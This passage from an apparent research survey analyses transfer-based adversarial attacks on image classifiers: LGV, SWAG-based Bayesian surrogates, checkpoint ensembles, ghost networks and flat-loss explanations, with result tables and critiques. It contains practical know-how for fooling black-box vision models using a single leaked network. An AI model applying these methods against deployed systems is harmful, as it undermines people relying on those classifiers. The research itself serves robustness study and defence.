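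Unlike LGV's training, this training made the surrogates more accurate. In 2023 results on CIFAR-10, the accuracy of the worst of 100 noisy copies rose from 90.59% to 91.91%, and that of the network at the centre rose from 91.68% to 92.65%.

#### Learning the spread from training

Plain noise uses the same σ for every weight. SWAG, a 2019 method whose name stands for stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian, estimates a separate spread for each weight from the values it takes during training. If one weight passes through 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 and another through 0.099, 0.100 and 0.101, the first gets noise about a hundred times larger. The attack then draws its members from

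w ~ N( w̄, Σ + σ²I )

where w̄ is the average of the weights during fine-tuning, Σ holds the measured variances and σ²I adds a little equal noise on top. SWAG can also record how weights vary together. Li and colleagues found that this made little difference and left it out, so the attacker stores only an average and a variance for each weight. For ResNet-50 that is about 200 MB, compared with 4 GB for LGV's 40 copies.

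Li and colleagues added these parts one at a time, using I-FGSM with a ResNet-18 source on CIFAR-10 (budget 4) and a ResNet-50 source on ImageNet (budget 8). These are the 2023 transfer rates:

| Surrogates | CIFAR-10, average of six targets | ImageNet, VGG-19 | ImageNet, Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model alone | 43.06% | 39.22% | 15.60% |
| Weight noise, no training | 57.36% | 66.70% | 31.04% |
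| Weight noise after fine-tuning | 78.98% | 93.48% | 51.02% |
| Fine-tuning and SWAG | 83.38% | 97.74% | 73.24% |

In 2023 tests on CIFAR-10, fine-tuning added 21.6 points to the result from noise alone, and SWAG added another 4.4. On Inception v3, SWAG added 22 points, slightly more than fine-tuning did.

It is hard to attribute all of that improvement to SWAG. Li and colleagues fine-tuned at a learning rate of 0.001 without SWAG and at 0.05, the rate LGV uses, with it. The last row of the table therefore reflects a learning rate fifty times higher as well as a different shape of noise, and the LGV experiments had already shown that a high rate produces good surrogates by itself. A run at 0.05 with equal noise on every weight would separate the two effects.

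LGV averaged 79.17% in the same CIFAR-10 test in 2023, almost exactly what fine-tuning reached without SWAG. The gap was wider on ImageNet, where LGV averaged 72.28% and the full Bayesian attack 91.33% over ten convolutional targets. Transformers were much harder to fool. The success rate on ViT-B was 21.66% for the full attack, 11.18% for LGV and 4.70% for the source model alone. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 resisted all three, with rates of 11.02%, 10.56% and 9.26%, respectively.

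### Perturbing the image as well

Later that year, the same group extended the attack in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples via Bayesian Attacks* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) by adding random noise to the image as well as to the weights. They reason that different networks preprocess the same image differently, so a target model never receives quite the same input as the surrogate. Each step of the attack draws five sets of weights and five noisy images and averages the gradient over all 25 pairs.

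They also replaced several of the old targets with newer networks, including four vision transformers. On this harder set their earlier attack, which had averaged 91.33%, averaged only 56.06%. They gave LGV five copies per step instead of one, which makes it stronger. These are the 2023 averages over ten ImageNet targets, with a ResNet-50 source and a budget of 8:

| Surrogates | Further training? | Average |
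|---|---|---|
| Source model alone | no | 20.47% |
| Noise on weights and image | no | 45.09% |
| The same, with image noise fitted to the attack's own path | no | 56.39% |
| LGV, five copies per step | yes | 45.20% |
| Earlier Bayesian attack | yes | 56.06% |
| Noise on weights and image | yes | 65.47% |
| The same, with SWAG for the weights | yes | 75.20% |

Surprisingly, adding noise to both the weights and the image matched LGV in 2023 without any training data, and better-shaped noise on the image alone matched the earlier Bayesian attack. To shape this noise, the attacker records the perturbations from successive attack steps and draws noise with a similar mean and spread. Matching these results takes 25 gradients per step, where LGV used five. An attacker with a single leaked network can therefore make up for much of the missing training by using more computing time.

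When they do fine-tune, Li and colleagues now train against the worst small change to each image as well as the worst change to the weights. They varied the two parts separately in 2023:

| Fine-tuning against | Average |
|---|---|
| neither | 47.66% |
| the worst weights | 55.58% |
| the worst images | 74.33% |
| both | 75.20% |

Once training included worst-case images, adding worst-case weights improved the result by less than a point. This fits poorly with the Bayesian account, in which the attack works by covering a distribution of plausible networks. The paper notes that training on worst-case images is close to mild adversarial training, which produces a different and apparently much better source model. It suggests that the weights should still represent a range of possible targets, but judging by these results, most of the benefit of fine-tuning comes from what the network learned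 about images.

Training surrogates more strongly on adversarial images made attacks more successful against defended targets but less successful against ordinary ones. In 2023 experiments without training against adversarial weights, increasing the strength tenfold raised the average attack success rate against five adversarially trained networks from 14.11% to 22.72%, while the average against ordinary networks fell from 74.33% to 47.43%.

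### Checkpoints from a single training run

LGV restarts training after it has finished, but the original run also produces many usable networks before it ends. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Checkpoints of a Single Model's Training* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) proposed saving those networks, called checkpoints, and attacking the best of them together.

They argue that a network first learns patterns that any network would need for the task, and later learns details of its own training images. Knowledge of those details doesn't carry over to other networks. To detect when a network is learning them, they use the accuracy gap, which is accuracy on the training images minus accuracy on separate validation images. A growing gap means the network is memorising.

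Selection works as follows:

1. Discard every checkpoint whose validation accuracy is below 60% of the final network's.
2. Give each remaining checkpoint an importance score, pₜ = exp(−k · gapₜ) / Σ exp(−k · gap), with k = 1.
3. Rank the checkpoints and keep the highest until their scores add up to 98% of the total.

Three checkpoints with gaps of 1, 3 and 10 percentage points get scores of 88%, 12% and 0.01%. The scores separate checkpoints this clearly only if the gap is in percentage points. As fractions, gaps of 0.01 and 0.10 would give nearly equal scores, but the paper's plot shows 40 checkpoints holding almost the whole total. At every step, the attack averages the gradients of the selected checkpoints with equal weight, whatever their scores.

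The source architecture was a ResNet-18, trained for 100 epochs. For comparison, Li and colleagues attacked an ordinary ensemble of a ResNet-18, an Inception v3 and two small transformers, all with ten steps of I-FGSM and a budget of 16 on ImageNet:

| Surrogates | Networks per step | Four convolutional targets | Four transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four different architectures | 4 | 52.4% | 37.6% |
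| LGV from ResNet-18 | 40 | 85.2% | 29.1% |
| LGV from ResNet-18 | 4 | 76.7% | 22.4% |
| ResNet-18 checkpoints | all selected | 89.1% | 33.3% |
| ResNet-18 checkpoints | 4 | 82.1% | 26.8% |
| ResNet-18 and ViT-Tiny checkpoints | all selected | 91.1% | 61.8% |

The headline comparison gives the checkpoints far more gradients than the ordinary ensemble. The rows with four networks per step are fairer, and there the checkpoints still beat the mixed ensemble by 30 points on convolutional targets but lost to it by 11 points on transformers. Adding a second run with a transformer more than closed that gap, while LGV gained nothing on transformers from the same addition. The checkpoints from one convolutional network evidently contain little of what a transformer would have contributed.

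On convolutional targets, the checkpoints chosen by the selection rule reached 89.1%, against 80.8% for checkpoints drawn uniformly at random. It is less clear why the rule helps. The ResNet-18 trained at a high learning rate for 30 epochs and then at a tenth of that rate for 30 more, and a network usually starts to memorise heavily once the rate drops. Choosing checkpoints with a small accuracy gap may therefore mostly select networks from the high-rate phase, the kind LGV collects on purpose. Li and colleagues did vary the schedule, but on CIFAR-10, where every version scored above 98%, so differences are hard to see.

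The CIFAR-10 comparison with LGV is also somewhat doubtful. LGV averaged 62.3% there with a budget of 16, but in 2023 it averaged 79.17% on CIFAR-10 from the same source architecture with a budget of 4. The targets differed, but a budget four times as large should make the attack much easier, so LGV was probably badly tuned for the comparison. The ImageNet result, where LGV trails the checkpoints by 4 to 5 points on convolutional targets, is a more believable measure of the difference.

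### Where "one source model" stops being accurate

A ghost network or a noisy copy is the source model plus some random numbers, and removing those numbers restores the source model. LGV's copies can't be turned back this way. In Gubri and colleagues' 2022 experiments, the training loss jumped from 0.95 to 3.1 during the first epochs at the high learning rate, which they interpreted as the weights leaving the minimum where the source model had settled. Averaging the copies produced a new network that, even without an ensemble, was a better surrogate than the source model, at 50.3% against 23.1%. *RobustBlack* also suggests that LGV changes the source model more fundamentally, since its training wiped out the defences of a hardened source model that ghost networks had left largely in place.

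LGV is better described as having one starting point than one source model. The Bayesian attack does perturb a single model, but that model is a fine-tuned version of the one the attacker began with. The checkpoint attack doesn't start from a source model. Its networks share an architecture, a random initialization and a training run, but the finished network has no special role and may not be selected.

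These distinctions decide who can use each method:

| | LGV | Bayesian attack with SWAG | Checkpoint attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts from | trained weights | trained weights | random weights |
| Training on ImageNet | 5 to 10 epochs | 10 epochs, at two gradients per batch | 100 epochs |
| What the attacker stores | up to 40 networks | an average and a variance per weight | one network per checkpoint |
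| Use with a downloaded network | yes, with training images | yes, with training images | only if its owner published the checkpoints |

All three need labelled images, which people who publish or leak a network don't always include. The images need not come from the target model's training set. When Li and colleagues trained their ResNet-18 on CIFAR-sized pictures taken from ImageNet, attacks made with its checkpoints fooled networks trained on CIFAR-10 98.2% of the time. Training on only 5,000 CIFAR-10 images that the target models had never seen gave 98.4%. On ImageNet, halving the training set to 600,000 images lowered the average success rate over the same eight targets from 61.2% to 58.9%.

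## Why perturbing one model helps

The attacks described so far work better with perturbed copies of one network, even though each copy alone is usually a worse surrogate than the original. Researchers have offered three main explanations. One is that the copies differ, so the adversarial example cannot overfit to any single one. Another is that changing the weights acts like adding noise to the image gradient, which smooths the attack. A third is that the perturbations lead the attack to a flatter region of the loss, where an image that maximizes the source model's loss also has a high loss on a slightly different target model.

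These explanations lead to different predictions. If overfitting is the full explanation, the attack needs several members, and almost any source of variety should help. If gradient noise is the explanation, the pattern of the noise across pixels should matter. If flatness is the explanation, a single flat network should be a good surrogate by itself, and perturbing it should add little.

### Changing the member between steps

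Ghost networks are good evidence for the overfitting explanation. In 2020, Li and colleagues got a far higher transfer rate by using a new ghost at every attack step than by using one ghost throughout, with the same amount of computation.

In 2022 Gubri and colleagues found the same with weight noise. They moved the source model's weights in ten random directions and ran whole attacks on the displaced copies. None of the directions raised the transfer rate, but drawing new noise at every step of the attack raised it on all eight targets, by 1 to 21 points.

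The random change has to pass through the network to help; varying the attack's direction isn't enough. In the 2022 tests, adding independent random noise to the image gradient at each step, with the weights unchanged, also gave the attack a different direction every time. It didn't help at any noise level from 0.0000001 to 0.01.

### Weight noise as noise on the gradient

A short derivation shows what passing through the network does. For small changes the image gradient g is roughly linear in the weights, as in the averaging of LGV's copies. Adding independent noise e with standard deviation σ to the source model's weights w therefore gives

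g(w + e) ≈ g(w) + J e

J is the same matrix of derivatives as before, with one row per pixel and one column per weight. The noise e averages zero, so J e does too, and its covariance is

E[ (J e)(J e)ᵀ ] = J · E[e eᵀ] · Jᵀ = σ² J Jᵀ

The attack therefore uses the source model's gradient plus noise with covariance σ²JJᵀ. The noise from perturbing the weights is larger at pixels whose gradient depends heavily on the exact weights, and it changes the gradient at groups of pixels together, whereas noise added directly to the gradient has the same variance at every pixel and no correlation between pixels.

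For example, with two pixels and two weights, J could be (2, 0; 2, 1). Changing the first weight shifts both pixels' gradients by the same amount, and changing the second shifts only the second pixel's. Then JJᵀ = (4, 4; 4, 5), so the noise in the two pixels' gradients has a correlation of about 0.89.

This explains how the two kinds of noise differ, but not why one of them helps. To first order the noise averages out, so an attack on many members together should become more like the attack on the source model. The opposite happened with ghost networks in 2020, where attacking ten together transferred better than attacking ten in turn. Ghost networks don't use Gaussian noise, but their random factors also average out to first order.

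The next term in the expansion gives a better answer. Averaged over the noise, the loss at an image x is

average loss ≈ L(x, w) + ½σ² · tr H(x)

where tr H(x) is the sum of the second derivatives of the loss with respect to each weight. Suppose an image exploits a quirk of the source model's exact weights. Its loss is high at w and falls when the weights move either way, so the second derivatives are negative and the average loss is lower than the loss at w. An attack on the average therefore avoids such images. The formula for random masks in *RaPA* has the same form. At this order, smoothing the attack with weight noise and looking for flat maxima come to nearly the same thing.

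### Flat maxima and shifted losses

Gubri and colleagues explain the benefit of flat maxima by misalignment between the models. The target model's loss looks like the source model's loss shifted slightly sideways, and an attack at a wide maximum keeps more of its loss after such a shift than one at a narrow maximum.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the target model errs wherever its loss is above 5. The source model's loss peaks at 10 at one point and falls by 6 for each unit of distance from it. At another point it peaks at 8 and falls by only 1 per unit. If the target's loss has the same shape but is shifted by one unit, it is 4 at the first point and 7 at the second, so only the lower maximum transfers.

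To test whether LGV finds flatter networks, they measured the Hessian of the ordinary training loss, the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to the weights. Its largest eigenvalue is the curvature in the sharpest direction, and its trace adds up the curvature in all directions. They also moved each network up to 100 units in random directions and recorded how much the loss rose. These are the 2022 results for ResNet-50:

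| Network | Largest eigenvalue | Trace | Rise in loss at 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 558 | 16,258 | 6.67 |
| One LGV copy | 168 | 4,295 | 1.12 |
| Average of the copies | 30 | 1,837 | 0.40 |

Near a minimum, moving a distance t in the sharpest direction raises the loss by about half the eigenvalue times t². At t = 0.1, the increase is about 2.8 for the source model and 0.15 for the average of the copies.

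Flat weights matter to an attacker only if they also make the loss flatter with respect to the image. In 2022, Gubri and colleagues plotted the loss, averaged over 500 photographs, on the plane through a clean photograph, an adversarial example made with LGV and one made on the source model. The source model's loss had a high, narrow maximum, while the LGV ensemble's had a broad one. A separately trained ResNet-50 had loss contours much like the LGV ensemble's but shifted, as the misalignment account predicts.

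Weight curvature can only be an indicator of some other property, because it can change without affecting the adversarial examples. In a network with ReLU activations, which pass positive values and zero out the rest, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 changes the weight Hessian but leaves the outputs, image gradients, and adversarial examples the same. Curvature comparisons are therefore safest between networks with the same architecture and similar training.

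The LGV results also contradict the simplest version of the flatness explanation. Each copy is flatter than the source model, but in the 2022 experiments, attacks on single copies generally transferred worse than attacks on the source, and much worse than attacks on the model made by averaging the copies' weights. The flattest network was not always the best surrogate either. For ResNet-like targets, the best surrogate on the straight line in weight space from the averaged model to the source was 15% to 54% of the way along.

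### The directions in which the weights spread

What the copies add as a group could come from their centre or from the way they spread around it. Gubri and colleagues separated the two by combining different centres with different spreads. One of the spreads came from a second LGV run, started from an independently trained ResNet-50. They subtracted that run's average from each of its copies and added the differences to the centre of the first run. These are the 2022 transfer rates, averaged over the eight targets at a budget of 4:

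| Spread around the centre | Source model as centre | Average of LGV copies as centre |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.1% | 50.3% |
| Random noise | 31.4% | 55.8% |
| Deviations from the other LGV run | 40.7% | 64.6% |
| The run's own deviations (LGV itself) | – | 70.9% |

Moving the centre without adding any spread gained 27 points, which the overfitting explanation doesn't predict. Adding spread gained up to 21 more, and the flatness of the centre doesn't predict that further gain.

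Most surprisingly, deviations borrowed from a network with a different random start worked better than random noise. In the 2022 tests, they beat noise by 8.6 points on average when added to the LGV average, including tests that limited the Euclidean length of the perturbation instead of the largest pixel change. When added to the ordinary source model, they beat noise by 10.0 points. Some directions in weight space seem to be useful for any ResNet-50 trained on these images.

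How widely the members can be spread also depends on the model at the centre. In 2022, Gubri and colleagues had to halve the deviations around the source model, because using them at full size lowered attack success by 32.8 points. The best random noise was also half as large around the source model (σ = 0.005) as around the LGV average (σ = 0.01). This agrees with the curvature measurements, since members can be spread more widely around a flatter centre before they stop working.

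The particular 40 copies hardly matter, since random combinations of their deviations reached 70.0% in 2022, within about a point of LGV. When Gubri and colleagues kept only the directions along which the copies varied most, the transfer rate to ResNet-like targets rose almost in proportion to the variance they kept. For Inception v3, each direction added about the same amount, regardless of how much the copies varied along it. The training directions that matter most for one ResNet are apparently less relevant to a network with a different architecture.

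### Ghost networks as stand-ins for weight sampling

When Gubri and colleagues call ghost networks and the Skip Gradient Method poor substitutes for moving through the weights, they assume that both methods roughly imitate such a move. For scaled skips in a ReLU network, the imitation is exact. Let c be the product of all the random factors up to a given block, and divide the activation entering that block by c. The rule x′ = λx + F(x) then becomes

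u′ = u + F(c · u) / (λc),  with u = x / c

This is an ordinary, unscaled skip connection around a branch with altered weights. The branch's first layer absorbs the factor c, its last layer absorbs 1/(λc), and the final classifier absorbs the remaining factor. A ghost of ResNet-50 is therefore a ResNet-50 with new weights, obtained by changing sixteen numbers.

The forty LGV copies span at most 39 directions, while random noise uses all 25.6 million and did slightly worse than ghost networks in 2022. LGV's advantage must therefore come from which directions it uses rather than how many.

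The Skip Gradient Method fits the claim less well, because it changes the gradient but not the predictions. Two networks that agree on every image have the same gradient, so no set of weights can reproduce both the original predictions and the changed gradient.

Adding these methods to LGV often lowered its transfer rate, which is evidence that they are poor proxies. In 2022, with the Euclidean limit, adding the Skip Gradient Method lowered the rate on all eight targets and reduced the average from 79.3% to 66.2%.

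That is weaker evidence than it looks. Under the same Euclidean limit, momentum also lowered LGV's average, to 74.1%, and Gubri and colleagues do not regard momentum as a proxy for weight sampling. The combination may have failed just because the perturbations damaged the members too much. The LGV copies had already lost accuracy, and the ghost setting had been chosen for an ordinary ResNet-50.

### Interactions between perturbed pixels

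Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, explain ghost networks and the Skip Gradient Method through the image alone. They treat the perturbed pixels as players in a cooperative game whose prize is the increase in the loss. Write v(S) for the increase when the attacker perturbs only the pixels in S. The interaction between pixels a and b is the average, over sets S of other pixels, of

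v(S with a and b) − v(S with a) − v(S with b) + v(S)

If perturbing pixel a alone raises the loss by 1, pixel b alone by 1 and both together by 5, their interaction is 3. When interactions are strong, the attack depends on the combined effect of many pixels, which may not be the same in another network.

When they approximated the loss by a quadratic, all the interactions summed to δᵀHδ, where δ is the whole perturbation and H here is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels. This sum is the curvature of the loss along the perturbation, so small interactions and a flat loss are closely related. Under the same approximation, they also proved that iterative attacks produce larger interactions than one-step attacks, which matches the earlier finding that I-FGSM transfers worse than FGSM.

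Despite their paper's title, Zhang and colleagues give only informal arguments about the two methods that matter here. They say the Skip Gradient Method resembles dropout on the gradient, and their earlier work had shown that dropout weakens interactions. They make the same argument for dropout ghosts. For ghosts with scaled skips, they argue that the random factors act roughly like noise on the network's output, which resembles noise on the image.

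The proofs for the other methods also ignore the sign and clipping operations. They rely on a result that H has no negative curvature. This would rule out any narrow peak between the clean image and the edge of the budget, so the theory conflicts with the explanation based on sharp maxima.

The experiments are more persuasive. Zhang and colleagues added a penalty on interactions to PGD and ran it from a ResNet-34 with a budget of 16, scoring every attack at the best of its 100 steps. Averaged over seven targets, the 2022 transfer rate rose from 41.9% to 69.6%. Adding the penalty to the Skip Gradient Method raised its rate only from 73.6% to 78.1%. We would expect this smaller gain if the Skip Gradient Method already reduces interactions. But the Skip Gradient Method alone also beat PGD with the penalty, so it probably does more than reduce interactions, unless the penalty, which they estimated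 on a coarse 16 × 16 grid, was too crude.

### Misleading flatness

If flat maxima transfer, an attacker can search for them directly by changing the image instead of the model. One method, RAP, looks for points where the loss changes little nearby, and another, PGN, looks for points where the gradient nearby is small. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) warns that both can settle on a small plateau surrounded by steep drops, which it calls deceptive flatness. The paper's own attack, AFA, penalises both the nearby change in loss and the size of the nearby gradient.

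With Inception v3 as the surrogate and a budget of 16, AFA fooled the vision transformer ViT-B/16 56.7% of the time, compared with 50.7% for PGN and 23.7% for RAP. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, AFA beat PGN by only one percentage point on the same target, 48.7% to 47.7%.

The flatness penalty probably did not produce these gains. AFA sums the gradients at four nearby points, with a small correction for flatness. In the published settings, the correction's weight is 0.5 times the step size, which is 16/255 divided by ten. If the code does exactly this, the correction changes each gradient's weight by less than 0.2%, so AFA is almost exactly an average over neighbouring images. An earlier version that had the penalty but did not sum over four points did much worse in the group's own comparison.

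The group also derived an upper bound on the attacker's average shortfall on the target model near the adversarial example. The bound is the sum of the shortfall on the source model, the flatness penalty and the largest difference between the two models' losses in that neighbourhood. Flattening the loss lowers only the penalty. If the target is a transformer and the source is a ResNet, the difference between their losses may be the largest of the three terms.

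### Surrogates trained to be flat

The most direct test of the flatness explanation uses one flat network and no ensemble. In *Going Further*, Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon (2023) built on the old observation that a surrogate transfers best if its training stops early. They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and divided the learning rate by ten after 50 and 100 epochs. Right after each cut, the curvature of the loss dropped and the transfer rate peaked. As training went on, the curvature slowly rose and the transfer rate fell. Cutting the learning rate at other epochs moved the peak to match, and a constant learning rate gave no peak.

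They then trained for flatness directly with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which trains against the worst weights within a radius ρ, as Li and colleagues did when fine-tuning their Bayesian surrogates. The usual radius is 0.05, but 0.3 gave the best transfer. On ImageNet at a budget of 4, a ResNet-50 trained this way in 2023 had an average transfer rate of 48.8% over ten targets, compared with 17.8% after ordinary training. Better classification can't explain the gain, because a ResNet-18 trained with the large radius was less accurate than an ordinary one (67.9% against 69.8%).

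So a single network can get a large gain with no change of members at all. This flat network takes twice the usual training computation, so it is no shortcut for an attacker with a finished model, but it allows a test of what the perturbations add. Gubri and colleagues applied the same attacks to the ordinary network and the flat one. The 2023 results below use the same targets and budget, and the gains are over the unmodified attack on the same network:

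| Attack | Ordinary network | Gain | Flat network | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 17.8% | – | 48.8% | – |
| Ghost networks | 27.8% | 10.0 | 52.8% | 4.0 |
| Skip Gradient Method | 29.3% | 11.5 | 51.5% | 2.7 |
| LGV | 53.5% | 35.7 | 54.7% | 5.9 |
| Momentum | 26.8% | 9.0 | 59.6% | 10.8 |
| DI | 47.0% | 29.2 | 72.5% | 23.7 |

Every method that changes the model lost more than half its gain on the flat network. Momentum and DI, which change the optimiser and the image, kept most or all of theirs, so a limit on how much the flat network could improve does not fully explain the losses. Perturbing a model and training it to be flat evidently provide much of the same benefit. The LGV row is the least clear, because ten epochs at a high learning rate move the weights away from their starting point.

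The remaining gain for ghost networks, 4 points, is roughly what the variety of members alone might contribute. A different Λ for the flat network could change that figure, since a flatter centre tolerates a wider spread.

It is still uncertain whether flat weights are the cause. A ResNet-50 trained on very slightly perturbed images, but not explicitly for flat weights, reached 49.7% in the same 2023 comparison. This fits the later Bayesian attack, where training against both the worst images and the worst weights was barely better than training against the worst images alone. Flat weights may be one of several ways to get a network whose loss changes smoothly with the image.

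## How close virtual ensembles come to independently trained models

In 2023, ghost networks added only 4 points to the transfer rate of a ResNet-50 that was already flat, so the members of a virtual ensemble may differ less usefully than separately trained networks would. Testing this requires measuring how much the members differ, which researchers do in at least three ways that don't always agree.

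### Three measures of difference

The usual way to compare two networks' outputs is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Let X and Y be the probabilities that the networks give to each class for one image, and let Z be the average of the two. Then

JSD(X, Y) = ½ D(X‖Z) + ½ D(Y‖Z),  with D(X‖Z) = Σ X_c · log(X_c / Z_c)

where the sum runs over the classes c. The result is 0 when the outputs are identical and log 2, or about 0.69, when the networks put all their probability on different classes. Suppose, with invented numbers and two classes, that one network gives the correct label a probability of 90% and the other gives it 80%. Their divergence is 0.010. If the second network gives it only 60%, the divergence is 0.063, although both networks still choose the same label.

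Another measure compares the gradients with respect to the image, usually by the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(g₁, g₂) = (g₁ · g₂) / (‖g₁‖ ‖g₂‖)

A cosine of 1 means the gradients point the same way, and 0 means they are at a right angle. The two-pixel gradients (0.6, −0.2) and (−0.1, −0.3) have a cosine of 0, yet following either one lowers the second pixel. Since an attack follows gradients, comparing them is more relevant to an attacker than comparing outputs.

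Networks can have the same outputs but different gradients. The sub-networks behind the Skip Gradient Method all make the same predictions as the source model, so the divergence between them is zero, but their gradients vary. Conversely, doubling the raw scores of a two-class network makes its probabilities more extreme, so it diverges from the original, but its gradient keeps the same direction at every image. I-FGSM therefore produces the same adversarial example on both networks.

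The third measure is agreement on which attacks transfer. The researcher builds one adversarial example on each of two surrogates, tries both on the same target model and counts how often both succeed or both fail. This measure is the closest of the three to the attacker's purpose, but it needs many target models.

### Ghosts against separately trained ResNet-50s

Li and colleagues, who devised ghost networks, compared pairs of networks by the divergence between their outputs, averaged over the ImageNet validation images. They took one ResNet-50, trained two more from scratch and made three ghosts of the first by scaling its skip connections. In their 2020 results, the three ghosts diverged from each other at least as much as the three trained networks did.

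This result doesn't establish that separate training is unnecessary for variety. The measurement used clean photographs, but an attack depends on how the networks respond to altered ones. The ghost networks had also lost about 10% of their accuracy by design, and a drop in accuracy makes a network differ from others even if it has learned nothing new.

Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, worked out how much disagreement such damage can produce. Suppose that a copy takes all its labels from a reference network of accuracy a* and then changes a random share p of them to other labels. If there are C classes and the copy ends up with accuracy a, it disagrees with the reference on a share

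p = (C − 1)(a* − a) / (C · a* − 1)

of the images. With 1,000 classes, a reference that is 76% accurate and a copy that is 66% accurate, p is about 13%. Two copies damaged independently would disagree with each other on about 25% of images, even though neither knows anything that the reference doesn't. To correct for this, Fort and colleagues divide the disagreement by the error rate of the damaged network. Li and colleagues made no such correction in 2020.

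Some of the ghosts' divergence may also come from changes in confidence. Random scaling can make a ghost's last activations much larger or smaller than the source model's, which can change the probabilities in a similar way to doubling the scores.

In their own 2019 experiments, Fort and colleagues compared independently trained networks with several ways of sampling around a single one. They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and tested it on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, which were unlike anything it had seen. For each method they drew five networks and measured the divergence among their outputs:

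| Five networks from | Divergence in 2019 |
|---|---|
| Separate random starts | 0.384 |
| Random directions around one network | 0.155 |
| One training run | 0.153 |
| Noise along five main directions of recent training | 0.087 |
| Noise with a separate spread for each weight | 0.034 |

The noise level in the last row is close to the one the Bayesian attack with SWAG uses, and at that level the independent networks diverged eleven times as much. These images are not adversarial either, but they show that the gap is large where the training data give little guidance.

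In 2019, Fort and colleagues also plotted diversity against accuracy for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Independently trained networks were more diverse than dropout samples or noisy copies of similar accuracy, and the gap grew with harder tasks and more powerful networks. The study did not test scaled skips, so it doesn't directly refute the 2020 result for ghosts, but it suggests that Li and colleagues would have found a gap if they had compared ghosts and trained networks at equal accuracy.

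#### Loss basins

The usual explanation for the gap between virtual ensembles and independently trained ones is that a virtual ensemble stays in one loss basin. Two networks share a basin if the loss stays low all along the straight line between their weights, and small random changes to a trained network leave it in its own basin. According to *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024), networks that start from different random weights reliably end up in different basins, and sharing a basin can reduce the variety of an ensemble's predictions.

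Further training doesn't necessarily move a network out of its basin. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, notes that copies saved during a single training run typically stay in one basin, and that SWAG covers only one. Distance between weights is a poor guide to how much two networks' predictions differ. In 2019, Fort and colleagues found that samples could lie far from the original network and still make similar predictions.

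### Thirty ghosts against three trained networks

Li and colleagues also compared ghosts with trained networks as surrogates, which is a better test for an attacker than comparing how much their outputs diverge. They used the same three ResNet-50s and a budget of 8. Experiments M2 to M6 used equal computation, with three gradients per step, while M1 attacked the source model alone with one gradient per step.

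The published averages need a correction first. M1 is the same attack as S1, but with I-FGSM the paper gives a transfer rate of 16.3% for S1 and 25.5% for M1. The difference disappears if the M averages cover all nine networks, including the source model, which the attack fools nearly every time. Eight targets at 16.3% and one at 100% average 25.6%. With MI-FGSM, the same calculation gives 37.2%, which is the published figure for M1.

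The M5 result points the same way. It used thirty ghosts and has a published rate of 38.3%, which would beat the 35.9% that S5 reached with a hundred. The last two columns below remove the source model, assuming that every attack fooled it. All the figures are from 2020:

| Experiment | Surrogates | I-FGSM, published | MI-FGSM, published | I-FGSM, source removed | MI-FGSM, source removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
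| M1 | the source model | 25.5% | 37.2% | 16.2% | 29.4% |
| M2 | three trained networks | 33.6% | 46.8% | 25.3% | 40.2% |
| M3 | three ghosts of one network | 28.9% | 37.2% | 20.0% | 29.4% |
| M4 | one ghost of each of three networks | 26.3% | 40.8% | 17.1% | 33.4% |
| M5 | thirty ghosts of one network | 38.3% | 52.5% | 30.6% | 46.6% |
| M6 | thirty ghosts of three networks | 41.1% | 54.3% | 33.7% | 48.6% |

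If an attack on ghosts failed to fool the source model on some images, its corrected rate would be slightly higher, but the order of the experiments wouldn't change.

M2 and M3 both use three members at every step, so comparing them shows how ghosts perform against the same number of trained networks. In 2020, the trained networks were ahead by 5 points with I-FGSM and by 11 with MI-FGSM. With MI-FGSM, three fixed ghosts were no better than the source model alone. This is hard to reconcile with the divergence result, where three ghosts looked at least as varied as three trained networks.

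M5 overtakes M2 by using more members. In 2020, M5's thirty ghosts of one network beat M2's three trained networks by about 5 points with I-FGSM and 6 with MI-FGSM, at the same computation per step. This is an advantage for an attacker who has only one network. M6, which spread the thirty ghosts over three trained networks, added only another 2 or 3 points. Li and colleagues concluded from these comparisons that separate training is less necessary.

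The experiments never attacked thirty independently trained networks, so the needed comparison is missing. M5 also took new ghosts at every step, which is known to help, while M2 kept the same three networks throughout. A fairer comparison for M5 would be thirty trained networks, used three at a time. M5 shows that many ghosts can beat a few trained networks, which is a weaker claim than that ghosts are as good as trained networks.

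Ghosts also improved attacks that already used several trained networks of different designs. In another 2020 experiment, Li and colleagues attacked five of six such networks together and tested the images on the sixth, holding out each network in turn. On average, adding ghosts raised I-FGSM's success rate from 61.3% to 73.0% and MI-FGSM's from 73.1% to 82.2%. When they added ghosts to the winning entry of a 2017 attack competition, its average success rate against three defences rose from 33.6% to 39.6%.

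### Copies from one cyclical training run

Before developing LGV, Gubri, Cordy and colleagues tried an intermediate approach in *Efficient and Transferable Adversarial Examples from Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020). They trained one network with cyclical stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (cSGLD). Each training cycle starts at a high learning rate, which moves the weights a long way, then lowers the rate so that the network settles. Near the end of the cycle, the method adds a little random noise to the weights and saves several copies.

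On ImageNet they ran five cycles of 45 epochs and saved three copies per cycle, which gave fifteen ResNet-50s after 225 epochs. An ordinary ResNet-50 took 130 epochs. The attack was a longitudinal ensemble of 50 steps. These are the I-FGSM transfer rates to another ResNet-50 in the version published in 2022, with a limit of 4 on the change to any pixel or, alternatively, a limit on the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation:

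| Surrogates | Training epochs | Pixel limit | Euclidean limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trained network | 130 | 57.8% | 65.0% |
| Two independent networks | 260 | 74.3% | 80.4% |
| Five independent networks | 650 | 92.8% | 94.5% |
| Fifteen independent networks | 1,950 | 98.3% | 98.5% |
| Fifteen copies from one cSGLD run | 225 | 90.8% | 94.4% |

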